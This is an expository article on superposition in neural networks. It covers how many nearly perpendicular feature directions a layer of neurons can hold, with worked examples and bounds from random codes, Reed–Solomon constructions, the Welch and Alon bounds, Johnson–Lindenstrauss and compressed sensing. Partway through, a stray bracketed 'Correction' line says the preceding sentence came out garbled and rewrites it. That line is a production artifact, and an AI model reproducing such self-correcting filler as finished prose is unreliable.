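# How Many Features a Layer of Neurons Can Represent

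## What it means to represent more features than there are neurons

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers made of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, usually applies a fixed function to it, and outputs one number. A layer of d neurons therefore turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of d numbers called the activation vector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's internal numbers to work out what it computes. They want to know which properties of the input, called features, the activation vector represents. For some kinds of data, d neurons can represent at most d features. But when only a few features are present in any one input, a layer can represent many more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

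### Features as directions

A feature assigns a number to every input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give as examples whether a text is a question, whether its sentiment is positive and whether it is about dogs. They define a feature's value as depending only on the text, so a feature exists whether or not any network represents it. There is less agreement about which properties count as features, so a count of features may depend on the definition used. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three working definitions without committing to any.

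*Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) begins with the simplest code. In a layer of three neurons, the vector (1, 0, 0) stands for "cat" and (0, 1, 0) for "dog", so the first neuron responds only to cats. This is a one-neuron-per-feature representation, and its neurons are monosemantic.

If three neurons can output negative numbers, they can represent "cat" as (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and "dog" as (2/3, −1/3, −2/3). A text about a cat activates all three neurons, and the first neuron outputs 2/3 for either animal. We can still read "cat" by taking the inner product of the activation vector with (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A cat text gives 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1, and a dog text gives 4/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 = 0. A text about both animals produces the sum of the two vectors, (4/3, 1/3, −1/3), whose inner product with each animal's vector is 1.

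In both codes "cat" is a direction in the three-dimensional space of activation vectors, and in the first code that direction runs along one neuron's axis. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks in general represent features as directions. Garg and colleagues write the activation vector as z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m, where z_i is the value of feature i and a_i is its representation vector, the direction in which the feature moves the activation vector. The features can be very complicated functions of the input, since only the step from feature values to activation vector has to be linear.

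Reading a feature takes a second vector, the probe b_i, whose inner product with the activation vector should be close to z_i. In the three-neuron example each feature's probe vector equals its representation vector, but the two can differ. Suppose "cat" is represented by (1, 0) and "happy" by (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. The probe (1, −0.75) returns exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Each probe must be perpendicular, or nearly so, to the *other* features' representation vectors, as Garg and colleagues point out with a similar cat-and-happy example.

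The evidence for the hypothesis is substantial but uneven. Simple linear probes recover many features from trained networks, and adding a feature's direction to the activations can change a language model's behaviour predictably. In the most famous example, which uses word embeddings (the vectors that represent words in a language system), "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", though the arithmetic is rougher than its fame suggests. When Guha repeated it with the token embeddings of a language model and left out tokens containing "king" or "woman", "queen" was among the forty nearest tokens but was not the nearest. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also cites recent findings of exceptions to the hypothesis, features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Most of the mathematics of superposition still assumes the hypothesis.

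### Two questions inside "a neuron per feature"

The idea that each feature needs its own neuron combines two claims. The first is that m features need m neurons, and the second is that each feature must line up with one neuron. One claim can be true while the other is false, and two neurons are enough to show this.

Suppose a layer of two neurons represents red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns red into (0.71, 0.71) and blue into (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now outputs 0.71 for both colours, so it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. This is not superposition, because the layer still holds only two features in two neurons, at right angles to each other, and rotating the vectors back by 45 degrees gives each colour its own axis again. With a third colour in the same plane, features outnumber neurons, and no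 rotation can give each colour its own axis because the plane has only two.

Superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. Elhage and colleagues note that a code with perpendicular feature directions can involve every neuron in every input and still hold no more features than dimensions. They also note that a linear readout gets the same information from such a code as from one with a separate neuron for each feature.

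Asking whether features align with neurons makes sense only in some layers. In a word embedding, the axes have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the following weights without changing the model's outputs. The axes differ from other directions in layers where an activation function acts on each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. It encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

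Lawrence Chan wrote *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024) because people in the field often mixed up the two ideas. He treats polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one explanation for it. The observation is well supported, and Chan cites an attempt to label the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, by having GPT-4, a later model, write a short explanation of each. Only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total, had an explanation that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity.

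Chan then lists other ways such neurons could arise. Training may stop at a good but imperfect solution that mixes features even though the network had room to represent them separately. A network may represent some features non-linearly, or may memorise data in a form that has no sensible features at all. The calculation itself may also call for mixing features. Chan's example is a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural method is to take the difference between the squares of x + y and x − y, so every neuron responds to both numbers even though the problem has only two dimensions. Chan concedes that he has no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and he thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity people observe. That seems a fair reading, since the alternatives remain possible and nobody has measured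 how much each contributes.

[Correction to the sentence just above, which came out garbled: it should read "The alternatives are live possibilities, and nobody has measured how much each contributes."]

### Interference and sparsity

When a layer has more feature directions than neurons, other active features can cause an error, called interference, in the reading of one feature. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their inner product is 0.31. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, reading feature 1 returns 1.31, so the interference is 0.31. Interference can also be negative. If features 1 and 3, whose directions are 144 degrees apart, are both active with value 1, the reading of feature 1 drops to 0.19. The coherence μ of a set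 of unit-length directions is the largest absolute inner product between any two different directions, which is 0.81 here.

The pentagon works well with one feature active, but if all five are active at once, their arrows cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. The scheme therefore needs sparsity, which means that the number k of features active on one input is much smaller than the total number m of features. Language plausibly meets this condition. Elhage and colleagues observe that language models contain information about individual people, including some of the paper's own authors, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens (the word fragments that such models process).

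Sparsity alone is not quite enough for a network to represent more features than it has neurons. If a network compresses m feature values into d numbers and reconstructs them using only linear steps, its reconstructions can fill only a d-dimensional space. When the m features vary independently and equally, the network therefore loses at least m − d features' worth of variation, whichever directions it uses. If training minimises the total squared error, the best the network can do is keep the d most important features and drop the rest, much like principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. Elhage and colleagues found that adding a ReLU at the end changed this outcome on sparse data but not on dense data, where most features are active most of the time.

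Suppose a layer has 100 neurons and there are 1,000 equally important features, with one active at a time at value 1. Keeping 100 features and dropping the other 900 gives an average squared error of 0.9. If all 1,000 are stored in random directions, each of the 999 inactive features reads about 0.1 too high or too low, and the squared errors add up to about 10, which is far worse. A non-linear step that sets readings below one half to zero removes almost all of that error.

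### Where the idea comes from

Neuroscientists and early neural-network researchers long ago contrasted local codes, which use one neuron per item, with distributed representations, which spread each item over many neurons. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) argues that the second term covers two different strategies, composition and superposition, using an example from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. To represent sixteen items, made up of four shapes in four colours, a local code needs sixteen neurons. Composition needs eight, four for shape and four for colour. Superposition needs only four, because four neurons that are each on or off have sixteen possible patterns. The two strategies trade off, because the more freely features combine, the fewer patterns remain for storing extra features.

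The earliest work on superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues know of is *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016; journal version 2018), which studies words with several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues argued that the embedding of "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the garment, the drawn match and the physical act, with each sense weighted by how often it occurs. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and retrained the embeddings. With 1,000 pairs, the vectors from GloVe, a common embedding method, had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

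They then searched for a set of directions from which every word vector could be built using only a few at a time. About 2,000 directions worked best in a space of 300 dimensions, with at most five per word. In the notation for layers, m ≈ 2,000, d = 300 and k = 5, where each input is a single word. Around 100 of the directions looked meaningless, and the last one or two assigned to a word were often wrong.

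Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the word "superposition" to the study of neurons in *Zoom In*. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found a neuron that detects cars from windows above and wheels below. The next layer had no pure car neuron and spread the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They proposed that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation by training small networks on artificial data whose true features they knew, and superposition clearly occurred. For large language models, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still classes superposition as a hypothesis.

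### Storing, reading and computing

"How many features can a layer represent?" has no single answer, because a layer can face three tasks.

- **Storing** requires only that different sets of active features leave different activation vectors, so that some procedure, however elaborate, could recover them.
- **Reading** requires that one inner product per feature recover its value to within a read-out error ε. This is roughly what a neuron in the next layer can do in a single step.
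- **Computing** requires the layer to produce m′ new features from those it receives, for instance "a question about a cat" from "question" and "cat".

Thorpe's four-neuron code stores all sixteen items without error, but most of the colours and shapes cannot be read by any weighted sum of the four neurons. Garg and colleagues prove that, for sparse features in general, reading by inner products takes more neurons than storing does. Computing with features is also limited by the number of weights that connect the layers.

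These results use big-O notation. When m is large, d = O(log m) means d stays below some fixed multiple of log m, and d = Ω(log m) means d stays above some fixed multiple of it. The notation doesn't specify the multiple, so it describes how the required number of neurons grows, not how many neurons a particular layer needs.

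## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a layer

A layer of d neurons has room for exactly d mutually perpendicular directions. None of them is a weighted sum of the others, so each takes up one of the layer's d dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe features in superposition as *almost* perpendicular. The number of such directions that fit depends on the coherence μ, the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between any two of them.

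If no two of m directions overlap by more than 1/m, they still need m neurons, as many as if they were perpendicular. Alon recalls the reason in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank* (2009). With fewer than m dimensions, some weighted sum of the m vectors would be zero, with weights that aren't all zero. In the inner product of that sum with the vector that has the largest weight, w, that vector contributes w. The other m − 1 vectors contribute at most w/m each, which is too little to cancel it.

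At larger overlaps the answer changes completely, and picking directions at random is enough to show it.

### Random directions

We can build a vector by flipping a fair coin for each of the layer's d neurons, writing 1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. Each squared entry is 1/d, so the vector has length 1. Multiplying two such vectors entry by entry gives 1/d where their signs agree and −1/d where they differ, so their inner product is the average of d fair flips worth +1 or −1. Its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.03 for a thousand neurons.

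An overlap much larger than that requires very lopsided flips. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, bounds the probability for one pair:

P(overlap > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2)

A set of m vectors contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair fails is no larger than the sum of the chances for all the pairs, whether or not the failures are independent. This step is the union bound, and here the sum is less than m² exp(−dμ²/2). Setting that equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, and solving for d gives

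d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m − ln δ)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Garg and colleagues use this derivation in their own proof that a layer can store exponentially many features. If δ is below 1, random drawing succeeds at least some of the time, so a suitable set of directions must exist.

With μ = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and a million directions, 2 ln m is 27.6 and −ln δ is 0.7, so d is 200 × 28.3, or about 5,700 neurons. In a layer of that size, the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than 0.1 is at most one in a trillion. A million vectors form about 500 billion pairs, so the chance that at least one pair does is at most one half. A billion directions, a thousand times as many, need about 8,400 neurons, which is only about 50% more, because d grows with the logarithm of m. Solving for m gives m = √δ × exp(dμ²/4), so at μ = 0.1 every 277 extra neurons double the number of directions.

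The allowed overlap matters much more than the number of features, as the formula shows for δ = 0.5:

| Largest overlap μ | Neurons for a million directions | Neurons for a billion directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,400 | 2,100 |
| 0.1 | 5,700 | 8,400 |
| 0.05 | 22,700 | 33,700 |
| 0.01 | 566,000 | 843,000 |

Halving the allowed overlap quadruples the number of neurons needed for the same number of directions. At μ = 0.01, a million random directions need more than half a million neurons, so the layer holds fewer than two features per neuron. The formula is also no use for small layers. At μ = 0.1, a layer with fewer than about 3,400 neurons gets fewer directions from the formula than it has neurons, so using each neuron's own axis as a direction gives more.

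### Better than random

The counts in the table are sufficient but not necessary. The union bound requires a random batch with no bad pairs, but we can tolerate a few by discarding one vector from each. If we draw two million random vectors in 3,050 dimensions, the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than 0.1 is below a million, so some draw has fewer than a million such pairs. Discarding one vector from each pair leaves at least a million directions, using little more than half the neurons listed in the table.

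Larsen and Nelson (2014) point out in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* that when the allowed overlap is small enough, directions built from Reed–Solomon codes need fewer dimensions than random directions. Reed–Solomon codes are error-correcting codes based on polynomials.

More than 1.8 million nearly perpendicular directions fit in a layer of 1,369 neurons. The neurons form 37 groups of 37, with both the groups and the neurons within each group numbered from 0 to 36. Each feature gets a different polynomial f of degree at most 3, with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 36 and arithmetic that wraps around at 37. There are 37⁴ = 1,874,161 such polynomials. In group x, the feature's vector has the entry 1/√37 at neuron f(x) and zero everywhere else. With one such entry in each of the 37 groups, the vector has length 1. Any two of these polynomials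 agree for at most three values of x, so their vectors share at most three neurons and have a dot product of at most 3/37, or about 0.08.

So 1,369 neurons can hold almost 1.9 million directions with overlaps below 0.1, whereas the random recipe took 5,700 neurons for a million. Each feature uses 37 neurons, and each neuron helps represent 50,653 features. This code shows that the random formula is a poor estimate of the most directions a layer can hold, though nothing suggests that a trained network would find this code.

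### The Welch bound

When m exceeds d, some of the m directions must overlap. The basic lower limit on this overlap is the Welch bound, which L. R. Welch published in 1974 in a paper on how weakly the signals in a set can correlate. Alon proves an equivalent inequality in a few lines.

The inner products of all m directions form a table with m rows and m columns. The diagonal entries are 1, because every direction has unit length, and the other entries lie between −μ and μ. The table has m eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches vectors along m perpendicular directions. The number of non-zero eigenvalues, called the table's rank, is at most d, because the feature directions lie in only d dimensions. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is m.

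If d numbers add up to m, their squares add up to at least m²/d, with equality when the numbers are all the same. The squares of the eigenvalues also add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries, which is at most m + m(m − 1)μ². Comparing the two gives

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the right-hand side is √(9,000 / 9,999,000), so some pair must overlap by at least 0.03. For three directions in a plane, some pair must overlap by at least 0.5, and with arrows 120 degrees apart, no pair overlaps by more than that. The bound cannot always be achieved. For five directions in a plane it is 0.61, while the pentagon from the previous section has a coherence of 0.81.

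The Welch bound allows relatively few directions when every overlap must be very small. Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, rearrange the inequality to show that if μ is at most 1/√(2d), then m is less than 2d. For example, a layer of 1,000 neurons can represent fewer than 2,000 features if overlaps are at most 0.022. Storing many more requires allowing overlaps of around 1/√d, which is roughly the overlap between two random directions.

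However many directions we add, the right-hand side of this inequality stays below 1/√d, so the inequality alone places no limit on m when the allowed overlap is above that level. For 1,000 neurons, 1/√d is 0.032, so an allowed overlap of 0.1 is well within the range where the inequality sets no limit.

### Alon's rank bound

Noga Alon closed this gap in 2003 by raising every entry of the table to a power before counting. Cubing, for example, leaves the 1s on the diagonal unchanged but shrinks an overlap of 0.1 to 0.001, so the new table is much closer to the identity matrix (1 on the diagonal, 0 everywhere else). Cubing also raises the rank, but only by a limited amount, because the cube of two vectors' inner product is the inner product of two longer vectors, whose entries come from all the products of three entries of the originals.

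Fitting a million directions into a layer with no overlap above 0.1 takes at least 144 neurons. With 143 neurons, the cubed table would have rank at most 497,640, because that is the number of ways to choose three entries out of 143 with repetition allowed. But the eigenvalue argument, applied to the cubed table with 0.001 in place of 0.1, shows that the rank must be at least 500,000, so 143 neurons are too few. For a billion directions, the fourth power works best and shows that at least 215 neurons are needed.

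Choosing the best power in general leads to Alon's bound. For μ between 1/√m and 1/2,

d ≥ c × log m / (μ² log(1/μ))

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on m, d or μ. Chawin and Haviv turn this into a cap on m. For μ between 1/√d and 1/2, the number of directions is at most 2 raised to the power C × dμ² log(1/μ), for some other constant C.

For a fixed μ, the maximum number of features grows exponentially with d, and no faster. Random directions show that it grows at least as fast as exp(dμ²/4), up to a constant factor, and Alon's bound keeps it below an exponential whose exponent is also a fixed multiple of d. Both results are needed, because Alon's bound doesn't show that the number grows at all, and the random construction doesn't rule out a better design that grows as fast as 2 to the power d².

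Malykhin's *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (2024) describes the same situation in terms of matrices. A matrix of rank d can match the m × m identity matrix to within 2√(ln m / d) in every entry, and any useful approximation needs a rank at least on the order of log m. For a million features and an error of 0.1, this formula gives 5,526 neurons, close to the 5,700 from the coin flips.

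The two limits are still far apart. For a million directions with overlaps of at most 0.1, the polynomial code shows that 1,369 neurons are enough, while the power argument shows only that more than 143 are needed. Some of the theoretical gap comes from the factor log(1/μ), which appears in Alon's bound but not in the random construction. Larsen and Nelson explain that nobody can remove this factor from the bound for all μ, because at very small overlaps the Reed–Solomon codes use fewer dimensions than random directions.

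Alon's bound is also useful for neural networks because the table need not be symmetric. Its entries can be the inner products of each feature's probe vector with every feature's representation vector, even when the two kinds of vector differ. This matters because features can be read even without low coherence among the representation vectors. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which the representation vectors all point in nearly the same direction. In outline, the example starts with perpendicular unit vectors c₁, c₂ and so on, plus two more, p and q, perpendicular to those and to each other. The vector c_i + 3p represents feature i, and the probe c_i + 3q reads it. Any two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, yet each probe returns 1 for its own feature and 0 for every other. The construction also works when the starting vectors are only nearly perpendicular,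 but with a larger constant in the number of neurons. Alon's bound still applies, since the table of probes against representations has rank at most d.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Discussions of superposition often cite a result that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. Their lemma is about distances between points. Take any N points in a Euclidean space of any dimension, and any ε between 0 and 1/2. Then there is a map f into a space of O(ε⁻² log N) dimensions such that, for every pair of points x and y,

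(1 − ε)‖x − y‖² ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖x − y‖²

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between x and y. The new dimension depends on the number of points and the accuracy, and the original dimension does not enter at all.

The usual proof resembles the coin-flip argument. A random linear map nearly preserves the length of any one fixed vector with high probability, and a union bound extends this to all N(N − 1)/2 differences between points at once. Larsen and Nelson warn that the statement about one fixed vector, known as the distributional Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, is sometimes called simply the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, although it is a different result.

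The lemma gives nearly perpendicular directions when applied to the origin and m perpendicular unit vectors, one per feature. The squared distance is 1 from the origin to each vector and 2 between any two vectors. The map changes these squared distances by at most ε and 2ε, respectively. Twice the inner product of two vectors equals the sum of their squared lengths minus the squared distance between them, so the inner product goes from 0 to at most 2ε in size. Rescaling the vectors to unit length barely changes this when ε is small. The lemma thus reproduces the exponential count from the coin-flip formula, but with an unspecified constant in the O-notation where that formula has explicit numbers.

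Mathematicians took decades to settle whether the lemma's dimension is the best possible. Alon's rank bound, which uses this arrangement of perpendicular vectors and the origin, came within a factor of log(1/ε) of that dimension. In 2014 Larsen and Nelson found sets of points for which every linear map needs on the order of ε⁻² log N dimensions. *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) extended this to all maps, linear or not, for nearly the whole range of useful ε. These results concern the hardest sets of points, and m perpendicular vectors are not always among them. The lemma's optimality therefore does not imply that m features always need on the order of μ⁻² log m neurons, and at small μ the Reed–Solomon codes need fewer.

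*The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) has since improved the construction for very small ε by replacing log N with log(2 + ε²N). This matches a lower bound by Alon and Klartag up to a constant factor, once one allows for the trivial options of keeping the original dimension or using N − 1 dimensions. The difference is slight when ε is large, but for a million points and ε = 0.01, the natural logarithm falls from 13.8 to 4.6. The random count is therefore least reliable in the bottom row of the table above, where it saves hardly any neurons. Jain's theorem doesn't specify its constant, so we can't use it to calculate a replacement.

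### Why small overlaps are not enough

Garg and colleagues call the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma suggestive for superposition but don't think it settles how many features a layer can hold. The lemma concerns only what is geometrically possible, so it doesn't establish whether training finds nearly perpendicular directions. It also preserves distances only between the N points chosen at the start. If these are the origin and the m single features, they cover only inputs with at most one active feature. An input with eleven active features is another point, so we would have to include it in the set too.

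Small errors from separate pairs can add up. In the 1,369-neuron code, an inactive feature can share three neurons with each of ten active features. Adding ten different nonzero constant multiples of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to the inactive feature's polynomial gives ten such features. No two directions overlap by more than 3/37, or about 0.08, but if the ten features all have value 1, the reading of the inactive one is 30/37, or 0.81. A threshold of one half would wrongly classify it as present. In general, k active features can cause an error of up to about kμ, so the acceptable overlap depends on how many features are active at once.

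## How sparsity and the method of reading limit the number of features

The number of features that fit in a layer depends on how many are active at once, how precisely the neurons output their values, and the decoder, which is the procedure that recovers the features from the activation vector. Changing these factors can take the number from a handful to unlimited, even in a layer of two neurons.

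### A hundred features on two neurons

Suppose 100 feature directions are equally spaced around a circle, 3.6 degrees apart. If one feature is active with value 1, the inner product of the activation vector with that feature's direction is 1, and with either neighbour's direction it is cos 3.6°, or about 0.998. A threshold of 0.999 therefore always picks out the active feature. But the two inner products differ by only 0.002, and with a million features the difference would be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

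The vectors of two neighbouring features point in almost the same direction, so when both features are active, the sum has a length of nearly 2. Both then read above the threshold of 0.999, but so do 32 inactive features. Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because an inactive feature can read higher than the active ones. When the two active features lie on either side of a third, the inactive feature in the middle reads 1.996 and the active ones read 1.992.

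A different decoder does better with the same activation vectors. If exactly two features are active, each with value 1, their sum points midway between them, and its length depends on the angle between them. The direction and length together identify the pair, unless the two features point in opposite directions and cancel to (0, 0).

With unlimited precision, even one neuron can store any number of yes/no features. If the first feature adds 1/2 to the neuron's output, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, the binary digits of the output show which features are active. This representation is linear and doesn't require sparsity, but storing a million features requires an output accurate to a million binary digits.

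The limit also depends on whether the activation vector has to be a sum of feature directions. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) studied output layers that attach several labels to one input, such as diagnosis codes to a hospital record. They proved that if the earlier layers can produce any activation vector, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for simple thresholds to read any k active labels, however many labels exist.

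The construction gives each label a position on a circle. The label's probe vector contains a constant and the sines and cosines of that position at frequencies 1 to k. For any activation vector, the readings around the circle form a wave that can cross zero up to 2k times. This is enough crossings that, for any k chosen labels, some activation vector gives positive readings for those labels and negative readings for all the others. The circle of 100 features is the case k = 1, with the threshold as the constant.

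One dataset used by Grivas and colleagues has 8,921 labels and at most 80 per record, so 161 dimensions would be enough in principle. An ordinary output layer they trained with 50 dimensions could not produce one combination of seven labels that occurs in the data. Even with enough dimensions, the region of activation vectors that produces each combination becomes tiny as more labels share the space, and a small error can push the vector out of it. Grivas and colleagues therefore also define a robust version of the property, in which the output must stay the same under any disturbance up to a given size.

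### A floor from counting bits

Finite precision sets a minimum number of neurons for every decoder. If each neuron outputs one of 256 levels (8 bits), then d neurons have 256ᵈ possible activation vectors. No decoder can distinguish two sets of active features that share an activation vector, so there must be at least as many vectors as sets.

There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 active features out of a million. Specifying one of them takes about 1,470 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number. A layer therefore needs at least 184 neurons if each holds 8 bits, or at least 92 if each holds 16. These minimums assume that each feature is either on or off, and features with more than two possible values would need more bits.

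*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the limit for any precision. If every neuron's output lies between −R and R, and two outputs must differ by at least s to count as different, d neurons can distinguish at most (1 + 2R/s)ᵈ messages. The survey also notes that without an assumption like this about precision, the number of dimensions alone doesn't limit the number of messages.

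The number of bits grows roughly as k log(m/k), so it is nearly proportional to the number of active features, k, but depends only weakly on the total, m. With 100 features active, going from a million features to a billion raises the minimum number of neurons from 184 to 309.

### Compressed sensing

Some decoders need only on the order of k log(m/k) neurons. They come from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few weighted sums. For a layer, the list is the m feature values and the weighted sums are the d neuron outputs.

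Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho showed in 2006 that, with suitably chosen representation vectors, d = O(k log(m/k)) neurons are enough for a decoder to recover every list with at most k active features exactly. Garg and colleagues summarise this classical result. The decoder uses ℓ1 minimisation, which means it picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector.

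For example, suppose a layer of two neurons represents three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If only the third feature is active, with value 1, the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). Feature values of (0.6, 0.8, 0) would produce the same vector, but their absolute values add up to 1.4. Those of the correct values, (0, 0, 1), add up to 1, so ℓ1 minimisation selects them. It also exactly recovers either of the other two features when that feature alone is active.

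When the first two features are both active at value 1, the activation vector is (1, 1), and ℓ1 minimisation wrongly returns (0.25, 0, 1.25). Two active features are too many for this layer. The mistake also proves that the decoder isn't linear, because a linear decoder that returned (1, 0, 0) for the first feature and (0, 1, 0) for the second would return (1, 1, 0) for their sum.

Every k-sparse list can be recovered only if no two such lists produce the same activation vector. The difference between two of them has at most 2k non-zero entries, so it is enough for the representation vectors to roughly preserve the length of every list with up to 2k non-zero entries, which is called the restricted isometry property. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a sufficient condition for recovery from Candès, under which squared lengths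 change by less than about 41%. Small errors in the activation vector then cause only small errors in the recovered feature values. Suitable random directions have the restricted isometry property once d is a large enough multiple of k log(m/k).

If k = 100 features are active out of m = 1,000,000, k ln(m/k) is about 921. The theorem's constant is unspecified, so 921 isn't the number of neurons needed.

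A neuron in the next layer computes one weighted sum and can't search through lists of feature values. Some non-linear decoders break the search into simple steps. For example, matching pursuit finds the feature whose direction best matches the activation vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats with what is left. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture of most language models, can carry out a related step-by-step method over several layers. It is unknown how much language models do this, and Vompa calls the connection speculative.

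### The cost of reading with one inner product

In a paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis that "features are directions" into two, which much of the writing on superposition treats as one. *Linear representation* means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of representation vectors, and *linear accessibility* means that each feature's value can be read with its own fixed probe vector.

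The three features in the ℓ1 example have the first property but not the second. The third direction is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so a probe that returns 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second must return 0.6 for the third instead of 0. Even the best probe for the first feature is wrong by 0.25 on some input with one active feature. ℓ1 minimisation makes no error on any such input.

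Garg and colleagues study how many neurons linear accessibility requires, meaning the smallest d at which some choice of representation and probe vectors reads every feature to within ε for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. For fixed ε, they prove that O(k² log m) neurons are enough and that on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) are necessary. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of neurons needed therefore grows in proportion to k² for linear reading, compared with k for compressed sensing.

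The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons if k stays fixed. Linear reading reduces how many features can be active together much more than it reduces how many the layer can hold in total.

**The upper bound.** The proof uses each feature's representation vector as its probe too, and picks random directions with coherence below ε/k. The interference from k active features then stays below ε. Putting μ = ε/k into the random-direction formula from the previous section gives

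d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m − ln δ)

where δ is the acceptable chance that the random draw fails. With a million features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, this comes to about 5,700 neurons for k = 5 and 22,700 for k = 10. For k = 100 it comes to 2.3 million, which is more than one neuron per feature, so a code without any superposition would be cheaper.

The previous section's polynomial code does better, handling up to six active features with 1,369 neurons. A larger version has 401 groups of 401 neurons and uses polynomials of degree at most 2. Any two features share at most two of their 401 neurons, so 100 active features cause an error of at most 200/401, just under one half. More than 64 million features can therefore be read from 160,801 neurons, so superposition can save neurons in the worst case even with 100 features active.

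Garg and colleagues use the table of inner products between probe and representation vectors to derive the lower bound. This table has rank at most d. Row i lists how strongly the probe for feature i responds to each feature. The diagonal entries lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, because each feature must be readable when it is active alone.

If row i had 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value, at least k of them would have the same sign. Activating only the features that correspond to k of these same-sign entries, each at value 1, would give an error of more than ε in the reading of the inactive feature i. So if the layer meets the requirement, no row can contain 2k such entries.

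Suppose that d is too small, with m = 1,000,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.5. The argument then has three steps.

1. Take any group of m/(4k + 1) features, which here is about 24,400. The part of the table for this group also has rank at most d. If d is below the bound, Alon's result on the rank of near-identity tables implies that this part contains an off-diagonal entry above ε/k, or 0.05. Every group of this size therefore contains a pair of features that interfere.
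2. Draw a graph with one point per feature and a line between any two that interfere. Turán's theorem limits how few lines a graph can have if every group of a given size contains at least one. Here there must be about 20 million.
3. Each line corresponds to at least one large entry in the table. Spread over a million rows, 20 million large entries average 20 per row, so some row has at least 20, which is 2k. At least ten of them have the same sign, and together they cause an error of more than 0.5.

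A layer that meets the requirement has no such row, so d can't be below the bound. Applying Alon's result to the whole table at once would guarantee only one interfering pair, which isn't enough to make k features add up.

The theorem requires ε to be larger than √5 × k^1.5/√m. Garg and colleagues consider this a minor restriction because they mainly have in mind k on the order of log m. For a million features and ε = 0.5, k can be at most 36, so the theorem doesn't cover 100 active features.

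A cruder argument does cover that case. Take ε = 0.5 again. In any row, the k largest positive off-diagonal entries add up to less than 1/2, so their squares add up to less than 1/4 and all smaller positive entries are below 1/(2k). The same is true of the negative entries. If we divide each row by its diagonal entry, which is above 1/2, the squares in a row add up to less than 3 + m/k². The rank of a table is at least the square of its diagonal sum divided by the sum of its squared entries, which gives

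d ≥ m / (3 + m/k²)

A linear decoder that has to work on every input with 100 active features out of a million therefore needs at least 9,709 neurons. The true minimum is between that and the 160,801 neurons the polynomial code uses.

### Adding a bias and a ReLU

A neuron usually adds a constant, called a bias, to its weighted sum and then applies an activation function such as ReLU. Garg and colleagues prove that the k² bound still holds with this extra step, even though the step might seem likely to remove interference.

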